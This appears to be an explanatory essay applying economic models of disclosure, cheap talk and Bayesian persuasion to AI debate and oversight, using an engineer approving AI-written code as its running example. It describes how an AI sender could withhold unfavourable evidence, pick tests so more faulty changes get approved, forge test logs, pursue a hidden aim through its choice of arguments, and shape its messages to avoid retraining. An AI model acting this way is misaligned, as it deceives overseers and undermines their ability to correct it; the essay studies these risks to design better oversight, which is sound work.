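# Economic models of disclosure and verification applied to AI debate

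## What do economics and AI debate have in common?

AI debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot evaluate unaided. Two AI systems argue against each other, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied the closely related problem of what a decision-maker can learn from better-informed parties who want to sway the decision. Both fields look for rules under which honesty is the informed party's best strategy. Even under such rules, training may produce a model that follows some other strategy.

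Suppose an AI system has written a large change to a company's software and reports that the change is safe. An engineer has to approve it before release but cannot read all of it. Sumner (2026) describes a similar change in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Over 11 days in May, copies of Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original code had 535,496 lines, and the change added about a million. Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, relied largely on a test suite with a million assertions and on further copies of Claude as reviewers. The reviewers received only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. One of them found a passage that compiled cleanly but freed a block of memory while another library still held a pointer to it.

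Most changes are far smaller, but reviewers are scarce for them too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat, so the study gives no sign that quality fell. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of code repositories in which many AI-generated changes received no review.

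Economists would describe the engineer's situation as a game. The AI system is the sender, the informed party that communicates. The engineer is the judge, the less informed party that decides after hearing the sender (economists usually write "receiver" or "principal"). Bias is the gap between the decision the sender wants and the one that is best for the judge. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) expresses bias in a form common in economics. The human's payoff is −(a − θ)² and the AI system's is −(a − θ − b)², where θ stands for the facts, a for the action and b for the bias. In that model the AI system takes the action, but the same formulas can describe an AI system that advises a human who acts.

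Suppose the change needs θ = 10 more hours of testing and the sender's bias is b = −4, so the sender prefers 6. If the engineer orders 10 hours, the engineer's payoff is 0 and the sender's is −16. At 6 hours the payoffs swap, and at 8 each side gets −4. If the code were much worse and needed 30 hours, the sender would prefer 26. The sender and the engineer disagree about how much testing to do, but both want worse code to be tested for longer, and that shared interest leaves some room for honest communication.

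Sumner writes that "The Claude that wrote the code wants the code to get accepted." The word "wants" needs care when applied to software, and Bergemann and colleagues offer two readings. Read literally, a system's preferences are the rewards it received in training, though they add that those rewards are complicated and the resulting preferences are often opaque. Alternatively, "preference" is shorthand for coherent behaviour. If a system's choices are stable enough, an observer can describe them as if they maximised some payoff. The economic models need only this weaker reading, but it still requires coherent behaviour, and how far current AI systems meet that requirement is an empirical question.

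An equilibrium is a set of strategies, with beliefs that fit them, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Suppose the sender gains from every approval, whatever the state of the code. If the engineer trusted every report, the sender would do better by reporting "safe" for faulty code too, so honest reporting with a trusting engineer is not an equilibrium. It is an equilibrium for the sender to report "safe" every time and the engineer to ignore the reports and decide on prior experience. The engineer learns nothing from a report that never varies, and the sender gains nothing by changing reports that the engineer ignores. Restoring honesty requires changing the mechanism, which is the set of rules that fix who may say what, what gets checked, and how decisions and rewards follow.

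### Four kinds of communication game

What the judge can learn depends heavily on what the sender is able to do. Economists distinguish at least four cases.

- In cheap talk, the sender can say anything at no cost and the judge cannot check it. A waiter who recommends the fish may think it the best dish, or may have been told to clear the fridge.
- In disclosure, the sender holds hard evidence, which it can withhold but cannot fake. The owner of a used car can leave the repair bills in a drawer but cannot produce an inspection certificate that no garage issued.
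- In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits in advance to a rule for how its messages will depend on the facts. A school does this when it fixes its grading policy before the exams and employers later read the grades.
- In costly verification, somebody can check the sender's claim, but at a price. Tax offices audit some returns and accept the rest.

In persuasion, commitment means fixing a rule beforehand and following it even when it later becomes unattractive. A school, for example, must not raise a weak student's grade after setting its grading rule, or employers will stop trusting its grades. *Information Bargaining* (2025) separates the sender's two advantages in persuasion, which are knowing more than the judge and making the first proposal. In disclosure, by contrast, a judge who knows that evidence exists can hold silence against the sender, and under some conditions this pressure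 leads the sender to reveal everything, a process economists call unraveling.

The engineer's problem can fall under any of the four headings. A bare statement that the code is safe is cheap talk. Logs from a testing system that the AI cannot edit are hard evidence, although the AI may still choose which logs to show. If the software team fixes the tests in advance and commits to publishing every result, the engineer faces a sender with commitment. An engineer who reads a few hundred selected lines closely is putting effort into verification, which may take much less effort than writing the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report that an automated reviewer caught a large share of known serious faults with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. However, the test set held only faults that people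 had already identified, and they warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

Hard evidence can include abilities as well as documents, and Bergemann and colleagues apply the idea to AI systems. An incapable system cannot pass a test, so a pass proves ability. A fail is ambiguous, because the system may lack the ability or may be hiding it by failing on purpose.

### How debate, consultancy and prover-verifier training work

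Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the basic game:

1. Two AI systems, the debaters, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

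"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when a debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge only has to follow a single line of argument, rather than compare every possible holiday. A debate about the engineer's code would work the same way. One system would answer that the code is safe, and the other would point to a line that frees memory twice. The first would reply that the program can never reach that line, and the engineer would only have to check whether that is true.

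Debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that in every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They separately hope that training can find such an equilibrium, at least approximately. They also require what economists call hard evidence, though they don't use the term. Debaters may reveal small parts of a source too large for the judge to read, but those parts must be genuine, since nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the coin stays hidden.

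Training debaters requires turning the judge's verdict into a number. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had debaters argue over reading-comprehension questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, itself a language model, saw only the passages they quoted. After two speeches from each side, the judge gave its confidence in its choice of winner. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected final confidence in the speaker's answer, which Arnesen and colleagues estimated by playing debates through to the end.

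They then compared pairs of speeches that defended the same answer to the same question. The formula P = σ(γr₀ − γr₁) turns the two speeches' rewards, r₀ and r₁, into a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first speech. σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and γ sets how much a difference in reward matters. For example, if the rewards are 0.8 and 0.6 and γ is 10, the target is σ(2), or about 0.88. Training moves the debater towards that degree of preference, then repeats the process on new debates between copies of the updated model. The debater is rewarded only for persuading the judge, whether or not its answer is correct.

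Consultancy is a comparison case without an opponent. One AI system, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, and its reward again comes from the judge's confidence. Arnesen and colleagues regard this as a simplified version of ordinary training on human feedback, in which a person rates an answer without help from a critic. The judge has to find any flaws in the argument without help. Before they retrained their judge model, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the assigned answer was right only half of the time. They also tested a version in which the judge reads two consultants, one for each answer. The consultants never see each other's arguments, so comparing this version with debate measures the effect of rebuttal alone.

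A sender with these rewards is more extreme than the one with the quadratic payoff. The payoff of the code-writing system with b = −4 still favored more testing for worse code. A debater or consultant with an assigned answer gains from the judge's belief in that answer whether or not it is true, so its payoff does not depend on θ. Its bias comes from the role the experimenters gave it. In Irving and colleagues' original game, the debaters choose their own answers, so a debater can choose the true one if truth is easier to defend.

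In prover-verifier training, the reward again depends on whether a solution is correct. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) applies this method to school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, a small model, the verifier, first learns to predict whether a solution is correct. It trains on a balanced mixture of solutions that provers wrote in earlier rounds, including the latest attempts to fool it. A larger model, the prover, then trains against that verifier in a randomly assigned role. The "helpful" role rewards correct, convincing solutions, and the "sneaky" role rewards wrong, convincing ones. A solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that does not, and among solutions that fit, the reward rises with the verifier's score.

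Kirchner and colleagues take their standard from proof systems in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Completeness means that the helpful prover finds correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, whatever a dishonest prover of the same kind writes. Neural networks will not meet either standard perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues look for approximate versions in practice. Their verifier sees one solution at a time, which makes the arrangement closer to consultancy than to debate. Training also depends on an answer key, which the engineer with a million lines of new code does not have.

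### Where the two fields meet

An economist would study everything the debaters convey, not only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) take this view in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. Suppose a debater is right that the code is unsafe and has twenty genuine faults to choose from. It can win with any of them, but its choice may give the engineer a low opinion of a particular colleague or supplier. Holland and colleagues write the debater's payoff as Φ + λΨ, where Φ measures success at the task, Ψ measures some hidden aim and λ is the weight on that aim. In their mathematical model of debate with cross-examination, small slants in the debater's claims don't affect the outcome, but the information they carry about an unrelated matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

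The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to bring economists to such problems through the Alignment Project, an international fund launched in July 2025. The project's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, posted on the Alignment Forum in August 2025 as *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory*, includes questions about how optimal information revelation interacts with debate and under what assumptions debate protocols fail. It refers researchers to Milgrom's 1981 paper on disclosure, Crawford and Sobel's 1982 paper on cheap talk, and Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 paper on persuasion. It also notes that training can rewrite the sender's payoffs in response to the sender's past behaviour, which most of the economic literature does not consider, and that a system aware of this might choose its messages to avoid the change. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects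 to advance AI alignment research* announced a grant to Bergemann, Morris and colleagues among the first awards, with total funding of £27 million. The stated aims of their project are to study how AI systems adapt to users' preferences and what designers should let the systems remember. These aims do not include debate, but the paper that resulted from the grant in September 2026 does analyse a weak monitor that regulates a stronger system. The Alignment Project has since closed to applications and considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026.

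## When does a speaker reveal everything it can prove?

Unraveling occurs when suspicion of silence leads a sender to reveal everything. Economists usually trace the idea to two papers about sellers and buyers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, concluded that the only seller of a new product could not mislead rational buyers about its quality. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who chooses which facts to show. In both models the seller may also make vague claims, as long as they are true, and neither model needs a law that forces the seller to speak.

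Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and the seller holds a certificate that states it. The seller wants the buyer, who is the judge here, to believe the quality is as high as possible. If the buyer assumes a silent seller has average quality, 5.5, every seller with quality 6 or more does better to show the certificate. Only sellers with qualities 1 to 5 stay silent, and their average is 3. Once the buyer assumes that silence means 3, sellers with 4 and 5 speak too. The average among silent sellers then falls to 2, so the seller with 3 speaks. That lowers the average to 1.5, so the seller with 2 speaks. Only a seller with quality 1 has no reason to speak, and the buyer can work through all these steps in advance and infer that quality from silence.

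Vague claims unravel in the same way. Grossman imagines a seller of closed boxes who says a box holds at least six apples. The buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The buyer always assumes the lowest number consistent with the seller's claim, so the seller can do no better than to state the true number.

Milgrom's proof reaches the same conclusion without going through rounds. Write x for the salesman's data, r(x) for his report and θ for the quality. The salesman could always have reported x exactly, so the report he chooses must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high: E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so the two sides have the same mean. Since the right side is never below the left, they must be equal in every case, and the salesman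 hides nothing that would change the buyer's estimate.

In another equilibrium, the buyer ignores every report and the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom excludes it by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to any report, including unexpected ones. That assumption seems safe for a person who sees a genuine certificate, but it is less safe for a judge model trained on examples in which no sender ever showed evidence.

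Besides a ban on lying, the argument needs four conditions. Disclosure must be free, and the judge must know which way the sender wants to push the decision, know that the sender has evidence, and actually be sceptical of silence. Each of these four can fail in AI oversight.

### What if disclosure is costly?

Now let quality θ be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and let the seller pay a cost c to prove it. If all sellers below a threshold t stay silent, their average quality is t/2. The seller at the threshold is indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, the worst fifth of sellers stay silent, and with a cost above 0.5, nobody speaks. The buyer values the silent sellers correctly on average but can no longer tell them apart. Robert Verrecchia analysed costly disclosure by company managers in 1983 and later surveyed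 the field in *Essays on Disclosure* (2001).

Grossman considered the case where proof costs more than the difference in value between the best and worst products, and found that a warranty can sometimes replace proof. Suppose a laptop is worth $1,000 to a buyer if it works and $200 if it breaks. A full warranty pays the buyer $800 if the laptop breaks, so the buyer gets $1,000 in value either way and doesn't need to know how reliable it is. The seller can therefore charge $1,000 for the laptop with the warranty. If good laptops break 10% of the time and bad ones 50%, the seller keeps an average of $920 from a good laptop and $600 from a bad one.

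Suppose a seller offers a laptop for $800 without a warranty. A seller of good laptops would lose by this, since $800 is less than $920, but a seller of bad ones would gain. The buyer can infer that the laptop is bad and therefore worth at most $600 without a warranty, so the buyer refuses. Warranties therefore unravel much as certificates do, provided that both sides can observe the breakdown and the buyer cannot cause it. A rough equivalent for an AI system would be to make its reward depend on faults that appear after release. This would work only if the faults appeared early enough to affect training.

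A limit on the judge's attention can keep most of the evidence hidden, even when the evidence is genuine, everybody knows that it exists, and the judge is as sceptical as the situation allows. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N facts. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. If five test scores are 9, 8, 6, 3 and 2 and the buyer has time for two, the salesman shows the 9 and the 8, and the buyer learns only that the other three are at most 8. An engineer who reads ten test results that an AI system has picked from a thousand is in the same position, and so is a judge who reads a short debate about a long document.

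### What if the judge does not know what the sender wants?

A laptop buyer knows that the seller wants the laptop to look good. Other senders' goals are harder to infer. For example, company managers usually want a high share price, but some may prefer modest expectations that they can later beat.

Suppose the sender is equally likely to want a high estimate or a low one, and the judge cannot tell which. Quality again lies between 0 and 1, and a is the judge's estimate after silence. A sender who wants a high estimate hides everything below a, and one who wants a low estimate hides everything above it. Averaging over the silent cases gives a = (a² + 1 − a²)/2 = 1/2, whatever value of a the judge first assumes. Silence therefore does not change the judge's estimate, and the sender hides the evidence half the time. The unraveling argument cannot start because silence no longer suggests low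 quality.

A debater with an assigned answer satisfies this assumption because the judge knows which answer it is defending, but an AI system with a hidden aim, like the one Holland and colleagues describe, does not. A second debater may supply what the first leaves out. An overseer with only one adviser has to work out which answer it favors before concluding anything from what it leaves out.

### What if the judge does not know whether evidence exists?

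In AI oversight, the hardest assumption to meet is probably that the judge knows what information the sender has. Milgrom notes that his model effectively lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests making the number of facts random and unverifiable, but leaves that case to others.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about information whose release would not affect the firm's earnings. One possible reason is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed Dye's model further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the simple example of a seller whose product test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and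 says nothing about a bad one, so when the seller is silent, the buyer cannot tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive.

To see how much stays hidden, let quality again be uniform between 0 and 1. The sender has proof of the quality with probability p, and otherwise cannot prove that it has none. Let t be the judge's estimate of quality after silence. A sender with proof shows it if quality is above t and hides it if quality is below t.

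Two groups are then silent. Senders without evidence make up a share 1 − p of all cases, and their average quality is 1/2. Senders who are hiding evidence make up a share pt, and their average quality is t/2. In equilibrium the judge's estimate must equal the average over both groups:

t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. With s = √(1 − p), the positive solution is t = s/(1 + s). The judge hears nothing in a share s of all cases, and the speaker is hiding evidence in a share 1 − s of those.

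| Chance that the sender has evidence (p) | Quality below which it stays silent (t) | Share of all cases that end in silence | Share of silences that hide evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even a small doubt about whether the sender has evidence therefore lets it hide a fair amount of bad news. A sender that has evidence 99% of the time can still hide the worst 9% of results. The judge also underrates senders who have no evidence. At p = 0.5, the judge rates every silent case at 0.41, while the true average is 0.5 for senders without evidence and about 0.21 for those hiding it.

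In the engineer's case, the AI system might report on most of the code but say nothing about one module. It may not have examined that module, or it may have found a fault and left it out. The engineer has to estimate p, and an estimate that is too low makes the engineer rate silence too highly. Suppose the engineer believes that the system has evidence half of the time, but it actually has evidence 90% of the time. The engineer rates silence at 0.41, the system hides everything below that, and the true average of the silent cases is only 0.27. An overseer who estimates p from one generation of models and keeps that estimate for a more capable one would make this error.

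Logs can reduce the engineer's doubt about what evidence the AI has. If a testing system outside the AI's control records every test run, the engineer knows which results exist. For those results p is effectively 1, so the engineer can infer that the AI withheld any it didn't report. But a log of test runs doesn't show what the AI worked out from reading the code, or whether an AI that failed to find a fault could have found it.

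Information from elsewhere can also draw out what a sender has withheld. Jung and Kwon consider investors who learn bad news independently. If the manager then releases evidence that things are not as bad as feared, investors can infer that the manager had been holding it back. Suppose investors assign a value of 0.41 when the manager is silent, and an outside report lowers this to 0.30. A manager who can prove a value of 0.35 would have stayed silent before the report but now gains by disclosing. An AI system might similarly release withheld evidence after an engineer finds a fault in a spot check. A greater chance of leaks does not always help, though. It makes bad news harder to hide, but it also makes the judge think better of a silence that no leak contradicts, so a sender gains more from hiding successfully.

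### Are people sceptical enough of silence?

Grossman stresses that the buyers in his model need no experience with the seller, because they work out what silence means by thinking about the seller's motives. Whether real people reason this way has to be tested by experiment.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to the receiver, who played the part of the judge, or stayed silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers earned more for more accurate ones. Senders could not lie, disclosure was free, and receivers knew both what the sender wanted and that the sender had seen a number. Under these conditions, complete unraveling would mean that receivers guess 1 when the sender stays silent, and that a sender gains nothing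 by hiding any number.

Senders instead showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. This made sense, because they predicted receivers' responses accurately on average, and they withheld more when they expected to gain more from silence. If receivers typically answer silence with a guess of 2.5, for instance, senders who hold a 1 or a 2 do better by hiding it. Many receivers misjudged what silence meant and were not sceptical enough, both in their guesses and in the beliefs they stated. Their guesses followed their beliefs closely, so carelessness in choosing a guess is unlikely to be the main explanation.

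Jin and colleagues found this excess trust in receivers who did not get repeated feedback. That qualification suggests that people can learn to distrust silence if they repeatedly see what silent senders were hiding, even though many do not work this out by reasoning alone. Most readers of a company report, or of an AI system's summary of its own work, never see what was left out. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, concludes from the experiment that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

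Trusting judges also harm sceptical ones. In the earlier example with qualities between 0 and 1, suppose half of all judges read silence as 0.5 and the other half correctly work out the average quality of the hidden results. If the sender hides results below t and does not know which kind of judge it faces, it expects silence to be worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × t/2. Setting this equal to t gives t = 1/3, so the sender hides the worst third of results from all judges. The sceptical judges correctly estimate the average hidden result at 1/6, but they learn less about each one than they would if all judges were sceptical.

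### Can an overseer be made sceptical?

A company could tell its engineers, or a judge model, to treat missing evidence as the worst possible evidence. This is the "extreme skepticism" of Milgrom's buyer, and it is the right rule if the sender certainly has the evidence and can show it for free. It can be a bad rule when the sender may have nothing to show.

The quadratic payoff from the engineer's problem, −(a − θ)², gives a way to compare instructions. Suppose the judge announces how it will read silence, and the sender responds by hiding whatever falls below that value. The average squared errors are:

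| How the judge reads silence | Sender has evidence half of the time | Sender has evidence 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| As average quality (0.5) | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| As the worst quality (0) | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| As the equilibrium estimate (0.41 or 0.24) | 0.057 | 0.019 |

Extreme scepticism gets senders to reveal all their evidence, but the judge then rates every sender without evidence at 0, when their average quality is 0.5. If the sender has evidence only half of the time, this is far worse than simple trust. The equilibrium estimate does best in both columns, and in this model no other fixed reading of silence beats it. A slightly harsher judge gets more evidence only from senders at the threshold, whose quality the judge was already estimating almost correctly, and misjudges the senders without evidence a little more. So the judge gains nothing by committing to be harsher than the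 evidence warrants. It would be useful to instruct the judge to estimate how likely this sender is to have this piece of evidence, and to discount silence by that much.

The other route is training with feedback, and the laboratory results give some reason to expect it to work on people. To train a judge model this way, the trainers need cases in which they know what information the sender had. They know this when they supply the material themselves, as Arnesen and colleagues did with their short stories. After each debate, the trainers could tell the judge which relevant passages the debaters had left out.

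A judge trained in this way may carry the wrong p into its later work, because the sender always has the evidence in these exercises but a deployed system often will not. Suppose a judge has learned to expect evidence 90% of the time and then meets a sender who has it half the time. The judge rates silence at 0.24 when the true average for silent cases is about 0.43, so it would delay a good deal of sound code. Training should therefore include cases in which the sender has no evidence, in roughly the proportion the judge will meet later.

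The timing of the judge's scepticism also matters. In the economic models, the sender anticipates how the judge will interpret silence and adjusts what it discloses. A trained AI may do this only if it was trained with a sceptical judge, so that withholding evidence lowered its reward. An overseer who becomes sceptical after training can draw better conclusions from what the AI leaves out, but may not get it to disclose any more evidence.

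A sceptical judge also gives a lower rating than deserved to a sender that has no evidence to show. A sender that cannot forge evidence has to accept this rating, but one that can forge a plausible test log has a reason to do so, which leaves the judge with claims it cannot check.

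## What can a judge learn from one biased speaker it cannot check?

If an AI system can forge a test log, the engineer has to treat the log as cheap talk. A judge can still learn something from cheap talk if the sender's interests partly overlap with its own. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, the sender knows a number and sends the judge a message about it. The judge then chooses an action, and the sender prefers a somewhat higher action than the judge does.

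### How much does a small bias hide?

Suppose θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. As in the engineer's problem, the judge's payoff is −(a − θ)² and the sender's is −(a − θ − b)². Let b = 1/20, so the sender always wants an action 0.05 above θ. If the judge believed every report, a sender who knew that θ was 0.30 would report 0.35. If the judge expected this and subtracted 0.05 from every report, the sender would add 0.10 instead. Each correction by the judge leads the sender to exaggerate more, so exact reports cannot be sustained.

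Vague reports can be credible even when precise ones are not. Suppose the sender says only whether θ is low, middling or high, and the judge picks the midpoint of the interval named. To exaggerate at all, the sender has to name the next interval, whose midpoint may be further from the choice it wants than the midpoint it would get by being honest.

For this to be an equilibrium, a sender exactly at a cut between two intervals must be indifferent between them. Call three neighbouring cuts t₀, t₁ and t₂. The sender at t₁ wants t₁ + b, which must lie halfway between the two midpoints, (t₀ + t₁)/2 and (t₁ + t₂)/2. Rearranging gives

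t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b, or 0.2, longer than the one below it. Three intervals have lengths x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4, which add up to 1 when x is about 0.133. The cuts fall at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the judge's three actions are about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. Four intervals would need a total length of more than 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, so three is the maximum.

The average squared error within an interval of length L is L²/12, and θ falls in that interval with probability L. The judge's expected loss is therefore (0.133³ + 0.333³ + 0.533³)/12, or about 0.016. With no information, the judge would choose 0.5 and lose 1/12, or about 0.083. The lecture slides *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025) give the general formula for N intervals, 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The table applies this formula to several biases. Four of them come from *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark that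 uses the exact intervals as a standard for language models.

| Bias (b) | Most intervals possible | Cuts | Judge's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

At a bias of 1/4, the upper of two intervals would have to be longer than the lower one by 1, the length of the whole range. A sender who knows that θ is 0 wants an action of 0.25, so it is indifferent between 0 and the judge's default of 0.5. A sender who knows that θ is higher prefers 0.5. So no sender gains from a low report, and the judge learns nothing.

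In the engineer's problem the bias runs the other way, because the AI system prefers 4 hours less testing. Suppose the code may need anything from 0 to 80 hours, so the bias is again 1/20 of the range. The engineer can learn only whether the code needs less than 43 hours, 43 to 69 hours, or more than 69. The shortest interval is now at the top, where a report goes most against the system's interest. The typical error (the square root of the expected loss) is about 10 hours, compared with 23 without any advice. The engineer fully corrects for the 4-hour bias, so the remaining error comes entirely from the vagueness that the bias causes in the reports.

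Honest reporting is easier when the possible facts are far apart. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) considers a θ that can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If the sender's bias is 3/16 and θ is 0, the sender gains by claiming 1/4, which is closer than 0 to the 3/16 it wants. If the bias is below 1/8, the true value is always closer to what the sender wants than the next value up, so the sender reports exactly.

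### Will the two sides reach the informative equilibrium?

Every cheap-talk game also has an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing, like the engineer who ignores a report that never varies. This is true even when both sides want the same action. The losses in the table are therefore the smallest the judge can expect in equilibrium.

Economists usually assume that people find the most informative equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel argued for this informally, and Wolitzky describes a test that Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed in 2008. The test rejects any equilibrium in which a sender at θ = 0 would prove that fact if it could. With a bias of 1/20, this sender wants the judge to choose 0.05. If the judge learns nothing and chooses 0.5, the sender would rather prove that θ is 0, so that the judge chooses 0. The same holds in the equilibrium with two intervals, where the lowest action is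 0.2. With three intervals the lowest action is 0.07, which the sender prefers to 0, so this equilibrium passes the test.

The formal case for this test relies on extra assumptions, such as a small cost of lying. Training for honesty might create that cost, but it is less clear that a model rewarded only for the judge's decisions would face one. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, analyse an adviser that learns from its payoffs by reinforcement, while the judge always gives the best response to the adviser's current behaviour. When the two have the same preferences, the adviser learns to send informative messages even if its messages start out uninformative. When their preferences differ, the adviser's behaviour never settles, but moves in cycles that convey a great deal of information and give higher payoffs than any fixed equilibrium. So the table may be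 too pessimistic about an adviser that is still learning, provided the judge can keep adjusting as the adviser's behaviour changes.

An AI system that gains from every approval is harder to learn from than one with a small bias. For a single yes-or-no decision, its cheap talk conveys nothing, because it would always send whichever message made approval more likely. A consultant that has been assigned an answer and cannot quote its source is in this position.

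A biased speaker can tell the judge more if the judge has several options. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two products whose values to the buyer are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The buyer will take at most one, and has an alternative whose value is also uniform between 0 and 1 but unknown to the seller. If the seller says which product is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. An AI system might likewise tell an engineer truthfully which of its two patches is better while giving no useful information on whether either is good enough. But the seller has the same chance of a sale whichever product it names, so even a slight preference for selling one of them could lead it to name that one when it is worse.

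### What changes if the sender commits to a rule?

In the quadratic example, the sender's lack of credibility hurts the sender too. Its expected loss is the judge's loss plus b², or about 0.018, but would be only 0.0025 if it reported exactly and the judge believed it. It would therefore commit to telling the truth if it could. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that other senders would use the power to commit differently.

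In their example, a prosecutor faces a court judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and who counts both kinds of mistake equally. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so with no further information the judge acquits everybody. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate (which tests to order, which questions to ask an expert) and must by law report the full outcome.

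A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, so when it points to guilt, the judge concludes that the defendant is guilty with probability 1/2, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

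The investigation doesn't make the judge more accurate. Acquitting everybody is right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, the judge correctly convicts 30 defendants and correctly acquits 40, which is again 70. With cheap talk, the judge would be equally accurate, but the prosecutor would win no convictions.

Kamenica and Gentzkow find the sender's best rule in general by plotting the sender's expected payoff against the judge's belief. A rule can spread the judge's beliefs out, but their average has to equal the starting belief. In the prosecutor's case, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the payoff curve bends upwards everywhere, as it does for the sender with quadratic payoffs, the sender gains from spreading beliefs as far as possible and reveals everything. If the curve bends downwards everywhere, the sender reveals nothing. The prosecutor's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief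 of 0.5, so the best rule produces only beliefs of 0 and 0.5.

The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose 30 of every 100 changes are sound, and the engineer will approve a change only if it is at least as likely to be sound as faulty. An AI system that chooses the tests could pick a set that all 30 sound changes pass, along with 30 of the 70 faulty ones. The engineer would approve 60 changes, half of them faulty. A complete and genuine log of the tests would not help the engineer, because the system decided what to test. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcome stays the same if the sender may also withhold results, as long as the judge knows which investigation took place and the sender cannot forge its results.

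They also show that a sender with commitment does at least as well as it could in any other communication game with the same payoffs. So the AI system, however eloquent, cannot get an engineer who reasons correctly to approve more than 60 of those 100 changes.

### Does training commit an AI system to a rule?

The argument for treating a trained model as a committed sender is that its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, are fixed before the engineer's question arrives. The model cannot change them when the honest answer is inconvenient. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models an AI company as committing to a rule for conversation, and compares this to fixing the weights of a particular version and deploying it. In this theory, the company is the strategic player and the user knows the rule.

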